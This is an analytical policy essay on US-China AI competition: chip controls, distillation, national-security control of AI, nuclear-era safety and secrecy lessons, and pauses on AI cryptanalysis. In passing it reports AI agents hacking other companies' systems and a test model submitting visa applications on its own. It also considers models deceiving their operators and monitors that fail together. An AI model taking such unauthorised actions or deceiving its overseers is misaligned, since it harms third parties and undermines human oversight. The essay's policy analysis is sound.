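Chinese companies used still more computing power abroad. Every leading Chinese model shows signs of having been trained on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips, possibly in foreign data centers, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The investment bank Jefferies expects the November rule to cut Nvidia's data center revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, a rough indication of how much Chinese demand the old rules let through.

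Amodei had been less worried about rented chips because the United States could cut off access immediately. Renting therefore gave the United States leverage over Chinese companies. The November rule removes most of that leverage and may also push those companies toward Huawei.

Another way around a shortage of chips is distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs. The Next Web reported that in September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of doing this on an "industrial" scale. Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended distillation in talks that July, calling it a standard technique. One American official called it the main reason Chinese models had caught up as far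 as they had, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, weakens the safety case for chip controls. It lets a developer with few chips benefit from the many chips used to train a rival's model, starting as soon as the rival releases that model. The leader can protect a long lead only by withholding its best models, and it loses customers by doing so. Amodei suggested developing statistical tests to show when one model has copied another, and noted that some companies hide their models' reasoning to make copying harder.

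In late 2026 the best Chinese models were still some months behind, much as Amodei had estimated almost two years earlier. Controls may well have stopped China from closing the gap, but they haven't produced the two-year lead his argument depends on.

Chatham House credits DeepSeek's success to efficient design and takes it as evidence that hardware restrictions are out of date. Amodei disagrees, because he thinks DeepSeek had about 50,000 advanced chips, only a third to a half as many as the leading American laboratories. If he is right, DeepSeek's success shows that the controls had not yet limited its chip supply very much by early 2025, rather than that clever engineering can overcome them.

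### Chips and the safety talks

The timing of events gives the least support to the claim that export controls undermine safety talks. Biden and Xi agreed to hold AI talks a month after the United States tightened the controls in October 2023. At the talks in Geneva, the Chinese side complained about American restrictions on its AI industry, and the talks soon lapsed. The restrictions could explain the lapse, but so could the approaching American election and a general lack of interest. China does sometimes suspend talks in protest, but when it suspended nuclear arms control discussions in July 2024, it cited American arms sales to Taiwan rather than chip controls.

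The two governments resumed their AI talks in 2026 while controls were in force. In October, China's commerce ministry condemned American sanctions over alleged theft of trade secrets and an American order for civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI. In the same statement, it urged Washington to "make good use of" the AI dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). In November, three days after the rule on rented chips, Xi and Trump promised more cooperation on AI.

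Controls may still limit what such talks can achieve. A Chinese negotiator has reason to suspect that any safety rule based on computing power is another way to keep China behind, and the dispute over chips takes up officials' time. The Shenzhen meeting produced no new agreement on advanced technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026). It is unclear whether the two sides would have agreed to more without the controls, partly because American officials had their own reasons to avoid binding limits.

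The entente strategy proposed using chips to bargain for safety, but the United States has not done that either. It allowed H200 sales to China in return for a share of the revenue, and the two countries kept chip controls out of their September talks on AI. An offer of chips in exchange for inspections or limits on training would have been worth a great deal to China in 2023. It is probably worth less now that China is turning down chips it could have bought.

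## Would national-security control make AI development less safe?

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. MeriTalk reported that this was the top recommendation of the commission's 32. The commission mostly wanted to pay private companies, not to set up the secret government laboratory that the phrase suggests. *U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* (2024) quotes its request for "broad multiyear contracting authority" and money for leading AI, cloud and data center businesses.

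Critics of AI warnings fear that the warnings will lead to a national-security project to develop AI. Such a project might make AI safer even while speeding it up, if security agencies handled the technology more carefully than companies do.

### From a crash program to a task force

No unified government AGI project followed. Axios' *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) reports that when two of the commissioners discussed the idea in February 2025, Washington was keen to outcompete China but had little interest in regulating AI companies.

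The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, moved quickly to use the companies' models. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) describes three memoranda from January 9, 2026, directing the department to adopt AI at wartime speed. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to run their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

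In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, Trump told agencies to give their staff the most advanced AI models "without delay" and promised "a decisive and enduring AI advantage" over any adversary. He also told them to make sure that no company could disable, degrade or materially change a model that the military depended on unless the government knew and approved.

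The Pentagon was then in a dispute with Anthropic over who decides how the military uses a model. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract in July 2025 and wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to use them for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). When negotiations failed, the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, which restricted defense contractors' use of Claude in Pentagon work.

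Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two separate laws. In August 2026 a judge in California called one designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Four days later Amodei joined other executives at the White House as their companies agreed to a voluntary safety accord. The companies promised to work with independent auditors and to try to keep their models from hacking into systems (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026).

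On October 4 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a committee that coordinates federal policy and doesn't build AI. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists its leaders as Clayton, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and the White House chief of staff.

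At its October 15 meeting, the task force adopted a charter that gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. It ordered a report on cybersecurity, biological risks, and "model control and accountability" but discussed no new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Its first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Michael is to build the system through which laboratories report such incidents, so a Pentagon official will receive early warnings about accidents at private companies.

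### How security control could weaken safety

A project meant to beat a rival sets its deadlines by the rival's pace. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote in a January memo that "speed wins", according to Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*. He added that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", a line also quoted in Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy*. "Alignment" here could mean either agreement among Pentagon offices or good behavior by AI, but in both cases Hegseth was telling his staff to accept more risk for speed. In a speech at SpaceX that month, he told them to treat barriers in testing and evaluation as operational risks, according to Lopez's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

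Suppose another month of testing an AI system would cut the chance of a disaster from 5% to 4%. If officials think the delay makes China three percentage points more likely to build such a system first, and they consider that as bad as the disaster, they will skip the tests. If the delay really adds only half a point, skipping them is a mistake. But the officials' estimate comes from secret intelligence, so few people can correct it.

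Security agencies also work under separate rules. Trump's June memorandum rescinded Biden's 2024 memorandum on national security AI and the guidance issued with it. That guidance had barred some uses, such as removing people from decisions about launching nuclear weapons. Trump gave officials 90 days to write a new policy, which is to match the civilian rules "to the extent appropriate", and 90 days to add a classified annex. The new rules may be strict, but outsiders won't be able to read all of them. State AI laws like those in California and New York generally can't govern how the federal government uses its own systems.

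A government project would also have fewer outside critics. The Anthropic researcher who resigned in protest in September 2026 could explain why in public, but someone leaving a classified project might be prosecuted for disclosing the same details. Companies that sell to the military have a different reason to keep quiet, because Trump's memorandum directs agencies to cancel contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. After what happened to Anthropic, a supplier might well hesitate to ask for limits.

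The Pentagon has a reasonable case here too. Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company, and a commander can't rely on a system that its maker might switch off during a battle. But the same rule creates a safety problem, because a company that discovered a model already in military use was deceiving its operators would need the government's approval before disabling or changing it.

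Officials may also choose staff partly for their loyalty. Oppenheimer, for example, opposed a crash program for the hydrogen bomb in 1949. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission took away his security clearance, after a review board held his lack of enthusiasm for the bomb against him. Vetting is a sensible way to look for spies, but other scientists learned from Oppenheimer's case that disagreeing about a weapon could end their access to it. In AI, vetting would also exclude many foreign researchers, some of whom work on safety.

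### The race story and military safety standards

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argue that talk of a race has already lowered the military's standards. They start with a distinction made by Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on commercial nuclear power. Measuring a risk is a job for experts, but in a democracy the public and its representatives should decide how much risk to accept. Khlaaf and West think AI companies have taken over both jobs.

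Traditional safety engineering starts with a limit on how often a system may fail. The strictest of four common grades allows a safety function to fail between once in 10,000 and once in 100,000 times it is needed, while the loosest allows between once in ten and once in 100. Engineers then write a safety case, an argument backed by evidence that the system meets its limit in a particular use. Khlaaf and West complain that AI companies have kept the term "safety case" but dropped the limit. The companies promise that a model won't cause "large-scale catastrophe", for example, without defining the phrase or saying how small the chance must be.

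They also object to general tests of a model's abilities. Aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design for particular conditions, not vehicles in general. But a Pentagon task force took the general approach when it set out to create a way of evaluating language models. A unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation" later replaced the task force.

The old standards would be very hard to meet. Testers need roughly 30,000 trials without a failure to be about 95% confident that a system fails less than once in 10,000 uses. The trials must also resemble the conditions in which soldiers will use the system, and a company may replace the model within months. Under such a standard, the military probably could not use today's models to choose targets at all, which Khlaaf and West might consider the right result.

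Hegseth's memo, written nine months later, fits the paper's argument about the race well. The evidence is weaker for the paper's claim that talk of "existential" risk has had the same effect, because Hegseth's reason for hurrying was military competition. The paper also treats AI systems acting on their own as speculation, which was easier to do in April 2025 than in September 2026, by which time OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems.

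### Why alignment may not suit a crash program

Even a well-run crash program might have the wrong goal. In *Against the Manhattan project framing of AI alignment* (2026), the philosophers Simon Friederich and Leonard Dung dispute five assumptions behind the idea that someone can simply "solve" alignment: that it is all or nothing, that it is a natural category rather than one people have drawn, that it is mainly a technical problem, that it is realistically achievable, and that researchers can clearly define how to measure it.

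The atomic bomb met most of these conditions. The physicists at the first test in July 1945 knew within seconds that it had worked, whether or not they agreed on its purpose. An AI system can follow instructions nearly all the time and still fail in a situation that nobody tested. Its makers may also disagree about whose instructions it should follow when a user, a company and a government want different things.

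Friederich and Dung warn that the Manhattan Project framing could lead society to develop and deploy AI faster than is responsible. Managers of a project with a defined endpoint have an incentive to announce that they have reached it. They might declare a model aligned because it passed the tests that were ready by the deadline, then give it more freedom than those tests justify.

This is a good objection to the usual picture of such a project, but it doesn't rule out spending a lot of public money on the problem. Governments have made flying much safer without "solving" air safety, by paying people to investigate crashes and change the rules afterward. A state AI project could do something similar if it had a permanent staff and no date by which it had to declare the problem solved. Private laboratories also tend to think of alignment as a problem they will solve once, so the objection isn't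 a reason to prefer them.

### How security control could strengthen safety

A government could do more than AI companies to stop the theft of models, because companies are poorly placed to resist a foreign intelligence service alone. If another country steals a model, it can remove the safeguards, and the developer loses some of the lead that would let it slow down to be careful. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that American data centers rely on Chinese manufacturers for key components, and that spies could tamper with many of them. Trump's June memorandum offers companies shared threat intelligence, joint attack exercises, help with vetting staff and better protection for data centers.

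Government control did not prevent theft from the Manhattan Project. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union detailed information about the bomb, and the first Soviet weapon closely followed the American design. Companies can also accept government help with security and stay private, as the memorandum proposes, so the risk of theft is a better reason to protect laboratories than to take them over.

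A single project could also stop companies from racing one another. A company that delays a release to run more tests may lose customers to its competitors, a risk that a government laboratory without competitors wouldn't face. This would matter a great deal if the main race to AGI is between American companies. But government work doesn't always remove competition. In 1952 the United States opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore, partly because supporters of the hydrogen bomb thought Los Alamos was too slow.

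Current policy does little to end the race between companies. The commission wanted contracts for many companies, the Pentagon has agreements with eight, and Trump told agencies in his memorandum to quickly bring in the best models from several suppliers. This approach keeps the military from depending on one vendor, but it also rewards the company with the newest model.

The strongest argument for state control is that a government could order all laboratories to stop work and check that they had. A company can stop only its own project. When several laboratories slowed down in September 2026, they had to hope that others would do the same.

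Washington has taken a few steps in this direction. Under the order Trump signed in June, the National Security Agency (NSA) runs classified tests to decide which models are capable enough at cyberattacks to need early review, according to SOFX's *Trump Signs AI Order Putting NSA at Center of Pre-Release Model Testing*. The NSA knows about methods of attack that no company could test for. But companies share their models voluntarily, and the order does not let the agency block a release. Even a power to halt would help only if officials were willing to use it, and in 2026 the president resisted when company heads asked for a slowdown.

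Armies have their own reasons to want AI they can control, since a weapon that does not follow orders is useless to them. Trump's memorandum tells agencies to prioritize research on keeping AI reliable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor and correct a system. Americans for Responsible Innovation is an advocacy group that wants more safeguards on AI. In its *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, the group's head, Brad Carson, praised the memorandum's plans for testing and for updated guidance on autonomous weapons.

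### The safety record of the nuclear weapons complex

The American nuclear weapons complex has been under security control for about 80 years, and its safety record is mixed. The plants that made the nuclear material did badly. In December 1949, engineers at Hanford, a plutonium plant in Washington State, deliberately released thousands of curies of radioactive iodine, apparently to practice detecting Soviet plants. The wind carried it over farms and towns. Residents learned of it in 1986, after local campaigners and journalists pressed the government to release its records.

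For decades, the agency that ran US nuclear weapons plants also decided whether they were safe. The Energy Department took over the plants in 1977 and maintained that hazardous waste law did not apply to them. A federal court rejected that position in 1984. In 1989, FBI agents raided Rocky Flats, a plant near Denver that made plutonium parts for warheads, and in 1992 its former operator pleaded guilty to environmental crimes. Cleaning up the whole weapons complex will cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

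The nuclear era is a worse model for AI safety than Khlaaf and West suggest. Starr's work on acceptable risk dealt mainly with commercial power stations, which outsiders could debate in public. Meanwhile, nuclear weapons plants were secretly contaminating their neighbors.

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan studied the forces that operated nuclear weapons. He compared two theories. One holds that disciplined organizations with plenty of backup systems can run dangerous technology almost without failure. The other holds that complicated, tightly connected systems will sometimes fail however hard people try. Sagan had expected the evidence to support the first theory, because no nuclear weapon had ever gone off by accident, but he found a long series of close calls that fitted the second.

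During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a military site in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off a sabotage alarm at bases across the region. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring triggered the wrong alarm, and pilots of nuclear-armed fighters prepared to take off, thinking war had begun. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them. The danger came from a safety device, and Sagan found that other backups had also caused danger.

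Sagan also found that the military often failed to learn from such events because people who expected blame had reason to hide or play down what went wrong. He argued that intense loyalty to an organization, which is supposed to make people careful, can also lead them to dismiss outside experts and cover up mistakes.

The designers of the warheads did much better. In January 1961 a B-52 broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. The breakup triggered several of the arming steps in one bomb, and a government engineer later concluded that a single switch had prevented an explosion. In 1968 the Pentagon required that a new warhead's chance of a nuclear explosion be below one in a million in an accident, and below one in a billion over its lifetime in normal conditions. To meet these limits, engineers added barriers that would pass only a very distinctive signal, and parts that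 would fail early in a fire and disable the bomb. They also developed explosives that are much harder to set off by accident.

The Pentagon has listed 32 serious accidents with nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980, and none caused a nuclear explosion. But the services were slow to replace older designs. Engineers at the Sandia laboratory began pressing for replacements in 1974, yet the air force kept one worrying type of missile on alert bombers until 1990, when the press and Congress took up the danger. The navy did not use a safer explosive in its newest submarine warhead because it was heavier and would have reduced the missile's range.

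The government could also halt nuclear weapons work. In 1988 it shut down its last reactors making tritium, a gas that boosts the yield of warheads, over safety problems, and the next year it stopped production at the Rocky Flats weapons plant. A company in a competitive market might have kept going. But the shutdowns came as the Cold War was ending, after decades in which the same government had kept unsafe plants open because it feared falling behind.

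### Which features would carry over to AI

The nuclear weapons program was more careful with its warheads than with its plants, and this is probably the most useful lesson for AI. An accidental nuclear explosion would have killed Americans and been impossible to hide, so the program spent heavily to prevent one. Contamination from the plants was slow and could be kept secret, so the program tolerated it. A state AI project would probably work hard to prevent a model from attacking its own operators. It would have less reason to act on early signs of trouble, such as a model that sometimes deceives its testers but still does useful work.

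The methods that made warheads safer carry over less well to AI. If two barriers each fail once in 1,000 accidents and fail independently, both will fail in one accident in a million. Engineers can measure a switch's failure rate by testing it thousands of times, but nobody can yet calculate one for a large AI model. Safeguards for AI are also often not independent. If one copy of a model monitors another, both may make the same mistake, much as the 1961 breakup set off several arming steps at once.

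Under national-security control, AI would also lose public scrutiny, which warheads never had. Millions of customers and many independent researchers use commercial models and publicize the faults they find. A model built only for secret work would have far fewer testers, all of whom would depend on the project for access.

Letting an agency judge the safety of work it wants to succeed did the most harm, and it is also the arrangement most likely to carry over to AI. Michael is to set up incident reporting while his own department, a major customer, presses for speed. So far, the United States has brought military urgency to AI while leaving development to competing companies. It has most of the disadvantages of a state project, yet the companies are still racing and the government has no firm power to stop them.

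Congress partly remedied the problem at the nuclear plants in 1988 by creating the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The board's experts have security clearances and can inspect the plants, but they don't work for the Energy Department. They cannot order a shutdown, but they publish recommendations, and the energy secretary has to respond publicly. A similar board for military AI could see secret test results without having a stake in meeting the deadline, and Congress could create one without taking over any company.

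## Secrecy, from atomic research to AI cryptography

If warning governments about AI makes them race, saying less might be safer. Secrecy can slow the spread of dangerous knowledge, because a rival who has to work something out alone usually takes longer. But a rival who notices a sudden silence can infer that the subject is worth studying. Secrecy also hides accidents, shuts out researchers who might have noticed a danger, and makes it harder for one country to check another's promises. American officials began trying to keep parts of nuclear physics secret in the 1940s. They began trying the same with cryptography (the mathematics of codes) in the 1970s and with AI in 2026.

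### Flerov and the missing papers

In early 1939 Leo Szilard asked other physicists to stop publishing work on chain reactions. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway, reporting in April that each uranium atom released several neutrons when it split, which made a chain reaction look likely. Within days, two scientists in Hamburg wrote to the German army about a possible new explosive, much as Szilard had feared.

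American journals began holding back fission papers in 1940, which may have hindered the German nuclear project. Enrico Fermi's measurements suggested that very pure graphite would work in a reactor, and he reluctantly agreed not to publish them. In Germany, Walther Bothe tested graphite that was probably impure and got a discouraging result. The German project relied instead on heavy water from Norway, which was scarce and vulnerable to Allied attack. Historians disagree about how much Bothe's mistake mattered, since some German scientists suspected that his graphite was impure.

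The missing papers led a young Soviet physicist, Georgy Flerov, to conclude that American and British physicists were working on a bomb. In 1940 he had helped discover that uranium atoms sometimes split without an outside trigger. In early 1942, while serving as an air force lieutenant, he visited a university library in Voronezh to see how foreign physicists had responded. He found no response, and noticed that the leading American and British physicists had stopped publishing on fission. In April he wrote to Stalin urging the Soviet Union to build a bomb.

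Flerov was right, but his letter probably changed less than the story suggests. Soviet agents had been sending Moscow details of British bomb research since the autumn of 1941, and the Soviet government restarted its uranium work only in September 1942, on a small scale. Wartime secrecy may have slowed Germany a little, but it mostly failed against the Soviet Union, more because of spies than because of the silence Flerov had noticed.

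### The Atomic Energy Act and the *Progressive* case

President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on August 1, 1946. Normally, information becomes secret when an official classifies it. Under the act, nearly all information about making atomic weapons or their fuel was secret from the moment it existed, even if a private citizen thought of it. It stayed secret until the new Atomic Energy Commission decided that publishing it would do no harm.

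Seven weeks earlier, Bernard Baruch had offered to share atomic knowledge with an international authority in stages. The act barred the United States from exchanging information even on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. Other countries would therefore have had to agree on safeguards before learning much about the technology they covered. The restriction can't have helped the talks, though they would very likely have failed without it.

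The act also shut out Britain, whose scientists had worked at Los Alamos. Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed in 1944 to continue atomic cooperation after the war, but they kept the agreement so secret that the senators who wrote the act didn't know about it. Britain, which might well have wanted its own bomb anyway, decided in January 1947 to build one and tested it in 1952. The law withheld the American design from Britain even though Klaus Fuchs had already described it to the Soviet Union.

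American and Soviet secrecy hid accidents and the deliberate release of iodine at Hanford in 1949. In 1957 a tank of radioactive waste exploded at a Soviet plutonium plant in the Urals, and the authorities eventually moved more than 10,000 people. Few outsiders knew until 1976, when the exiled biologist Zhores Medvedev described the disaster in a British magazine. The CIA had known for years that something serious had happened there but had not said so publicly, even though American plants also stored such waste in tanks.

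In 1979 the government tried to use the act to stop a magazine article. Howard Morland, a freelance writer with no security clearance, had worked out the basic design of the hydrogen bomb from public sources, interviews and tours of weapons plants. He wanted to show that secrecy mostly kept Americans from debating their own arsenal. In March a federal judge barred *The Progressive*, a small Wisconsin magazine, from printing the article, reasoning that wrongly allowing publication might contribute to nuclear annihilation.

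To win, the government's lawyers had to argue that the article was accurate enough to be dangerous, which publicly confirmed that Morland was largely right. Other amateurs started looking for the secret, and one of them found a detailed weapons report on open shelves at Los Alamos. In September a newspaper printed a letter containing similar information. The government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* published the article that November. There is no public evidence that the article helped any country build a hydrogen bomb, which also requires a working atomic bomb and large industrial capacity.

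In the *Progressive* case, then, trying to keep the secret mainly drew attention to it. Across the decades after 1946, secrecy hid accidents and limited outside criticism, and these harms are better documented than its benefits. Keeping engineering details secret must have slowed some countries' bomb programs, but the difficulty of producing bomb-grade uranium and plutonium probably slowed them more.

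### The NSA and the academic cryptographers

The NSA breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. Until the 1970s, very few people outside governments studied either subject. In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published a way for two people who had never met to agree on a secret key over an open line.

In July 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, wrote to the engineering society sponsoring a cryptography conference. He warned that sharing such work with foreigners might break arms export laws. The NSA said he had acted on his own. On the advice of Stanford's lawyers, Hellman presented two of his students' papers himself, because the university could defend a professor more easily. The government prosecuted nobody, and newspapers that had ignored the subject began to cover it.

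The next year the government imposed a secrecy order on an invention by George Davida, a computer scientist in Milwaukee, then withdrew it after his university protested. The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, said he would like authority over cryptography similar to the government's authority over atomic energy, but Congress never granted it. In 1981 a panel of academics and officials recommended a compromise in which authors would send papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes, but authors could refuse. Davida, who sat on the panel, dissented.

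The review did little damage, because the NSA asked for few changes and many researchers ignored it. The field grew quickly, with annual conferences in California and Europe. In 1989 the NSA objected to a paper by Ralph Merkle, and his employer, Xerox, held it back. An activist who had obtained a copy then posted it online.

Intelligence agencies did better at keeping their own discoveries secret. A British government mathematician, Clifford Cocks, devised an important form of public-key encryption in 1973, and three researchers at MIT reinvented it in 1977. In 1974 an IBM team found a powerful way to attack many ciphers and kept it secret at the NSA's request. Academics did not publish the method until 1990. Secrecy kept the methods from the public for about four years in the first case and 16 in the second. The difference probably depended on how many outsiders were working on each problem.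 Very few studied how to break ciphers in the 1970s.

Inman's worry was reasonable, because strong public encryption also protects criminals and hostile governments. But openness let banks and online shops use methods that skilled strangers had spent years trying to break.

Open research in cryptography may help with arms control. In 1985 Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Two years later, at the army's request, the US Patent Office briefly put a secrecy order on related work by three Israeli researchers who had already lectured about it abroad. In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed using the idea to let inspectors confirm that a warhead is genuine without learning its design. If the government had suppressed zero-knowledge proofs in the 1980s,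 it would have held back a possible way to verify treaties.

### The NSA's request of 2026

AI companies at first treated cryptography much as academics do. On July 28, 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) openly described attacks found with its Mythos model, none of which affected systems in use. Willison (2026) quoted the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thought there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at finding such attacks. The world was then choosing "post-quantum" encryption standards, meant to withstand future quantum computers, and AI could test them before everybody depended on them.

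The companies also made discoveries that did affect encryption in use, and they handled these differently. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that private talks with the Trump administration had been going on since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials that they were progressing much faster than expected. They had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it.

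VandeHei says it is unclear whether every company paused. But two people told Reuters that all three had, with Anthropic waiting since October and Google nearly at a standstill since November, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026).

On December 2 the NSA and two other federal offices announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption in use. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Even so, the NSA told the operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption.

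In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models and had promptly told the government. The companies said they had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They defended testing models for the ability to find weaknesses, arguing that early discovery gives defenders time to act, and cited Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries. This defense is hard to reconcile with reports that both companies had stopped, and the statement did not mention a pause. The next day, Sam Altman said on a podcast that the government was right to decide how such work was done and who saw it.

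*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) appeared the day before the joint statement. Goldwasser welcomed closer coordination with security agencies and thought researchers should disclose dangerous discoveries carefully, so that defenders have time to respond. But she distinguished this from slowing discovery itself. People trust encryption because experts have openly attacked it for decades, and nobody can assume that mathematics will stay within one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though she was also defending the way her field has worked since the 1980s.

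Reuters' sources said the NSA was considering going beyond a pause, with security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work at AI companies, a first look at any significant findings, and limits on what commercial users could do. Geo News notes that it was unclear whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. The security expert Christopher Soghoian said "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math" and predicted that the effort would fail because foreign companies would do the research instead.

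### Theft, rediscovery and the clue in an announcement

Soghoian and the intelligence officials worry about different ways China could get the same results. If China is likely to steal them, American research helps China, and a pause makes sense because China can't steal results that don't exist. The Fuchs case is a good precedent for this fear. But if China is likely to find the weaknesses on its own, a pause only leaves Americans less prepared.

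The timing supports Soghoian and Goldwasser. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and cited estimates that Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones. If the same gap applies to cryptography, the pause has already used up almost two-thirds of it. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish replacing their own encryption in the first half of 2027, and most organizations will surely take longer. China could therefore find the weaknesses while much of the world is still exposed to them. But the general ability of Chinese models is only a rough guide to when that might happen, because Chinese researchers might not look in the right place.

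When officials announced the discoveries, they made it easier for others to know where to look. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collected early reactions to the NSA's advice. Within a day, outside experts were using its wording to infer which kinds of encryption were vulnerable. Bitcoin, which depends on encryption, fell sharply. An announcement can also justify a larger search, even if it gives no hint about the method. Suppose an agency would gain $1 billion from a successful attack but sees only a 5% chance that one is within reach. It should spend at most $50 million on the search. If an announcement raises that chance to 50%, it should be willing to spend up to $500 million.

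The NSA could hardly have avoided giving this clue, because people won't hurry to replace their encryption unless somebody tells them it may be weak. Complete silence would have protected the secret better but left everyone using the weak encryption. In the first week of December, the announcement's main visible effect was to show how valuable the discoveries were, though this was partly deliberate and helped defenders somewhat. Nobody knows yet how long withholding the details will delay an attacker.

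Giving the NSA a first look has another drawback, because the agency also breaks foreign codes and so has a reason to leave a weakness unrepaired for a while. The NSA reportedly used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years before hackers obtained its tool and published it in 2017. Criminals and North Korea then used the tool in attacks that disrupted British hospitals and many companies.

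### What secrecy about AI most resembles

Most secrecy at AI companies is ordinary trade secrecy. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size and details of its training data, citing both competition and safety. The physicists of 1940 gave up credit for their discoveries by keeping quiet, whereas a company that keeps quiet usually protects its profits. It may also have good safety reasons, but outsiders can't easily tell which reason decided the matter. The company also decides whether to reveal its own accidents and failed tests, an arrangement that worked badly at the nuclear weapons plants.

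In practice, the government's requests are closer to the Atomic Energy Act than to the NSA's voluntary review of 1981, though they take the same form as the review. A professor working with pencil and paper could ignore the NSA. Refusing is harder for the few companies that own the most capable models, because they need huge data centers and want federal contracts. The proposed clearances would make the requests even more like the Act. According to Geo News, some foreign cryptographers could lose access to their own work, much as British scientists lost access to a project they had helped to build.

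This government secrecy extends beyond cryptography. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several, "like a secret regulatory regime." He thinks this is sensible, and it may have prevented harm. But other developers can't learn from a dangerous model if they never hear what was wrong with it, and independent researchers can't check whether officials judged it correctly.

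Secret restraint also does nothing to reassure a rival. If even a well-connected American reporter can't establish which American companies have paused, Chinese officials have little chance of finding out. From Beijing, a laboratory that has stopped work on code-breaking looks the same as one that has carried on but stopped publishing. When papers on nuclear fission stopped appearing, Flerov assumed that the research was continuing in secret.

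## Presenting AI as a risk to manage instead of an enemy to defeat

People who fear that warnings about AI will backfire can still describe the danger in a way that gives governments precautions to take without giving them an enemy to beat. Ole Wæver argued for something similar, which he called desecuritization, the return of an issue to ordinary politics.

### Four ways out of emergency politics

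A minister can't desecuritize an issue by announcing that it is no longer a threat, because the announcement keeps the discussion on threats. Lene Hansen, a Danish political scientist, makes this point in *Reconstructing desecuritisation* (2011) and describes four forms that desecuritization has taken.

In change through stabilization, the conflict continues, but the rivals accept each other as legitimate and stop treating every dispute as a matter of survival. Hansen models this on Cold War détente. Its drawback is that it protects the existing order. Wæver's version of détente, for example, ruled out direct Western support for opposition movements in the East. Rearticulation goes further and settles the dispute. Danes and Germans fought two wars over their border in the nineteenth century, but after a referendum in 1920 and decades of fair treatment for minorities, hardly anyone argues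 about it today.

The other two forms, replacement and silencing, are less attractive. In replacement, a new threat takes the place of the old one, as when Turkey improved its relations with Syria and Iran while coming to see northern Iraq as a danger. Some theorists think this always happens, because a political community needs an enemy to define itself. In silencing, the issue drops out of discussion, and so do the people it affects. After Sierra Leone's civil war, aid organizations described female fighters as victims, and the money for returning fighters went to men.

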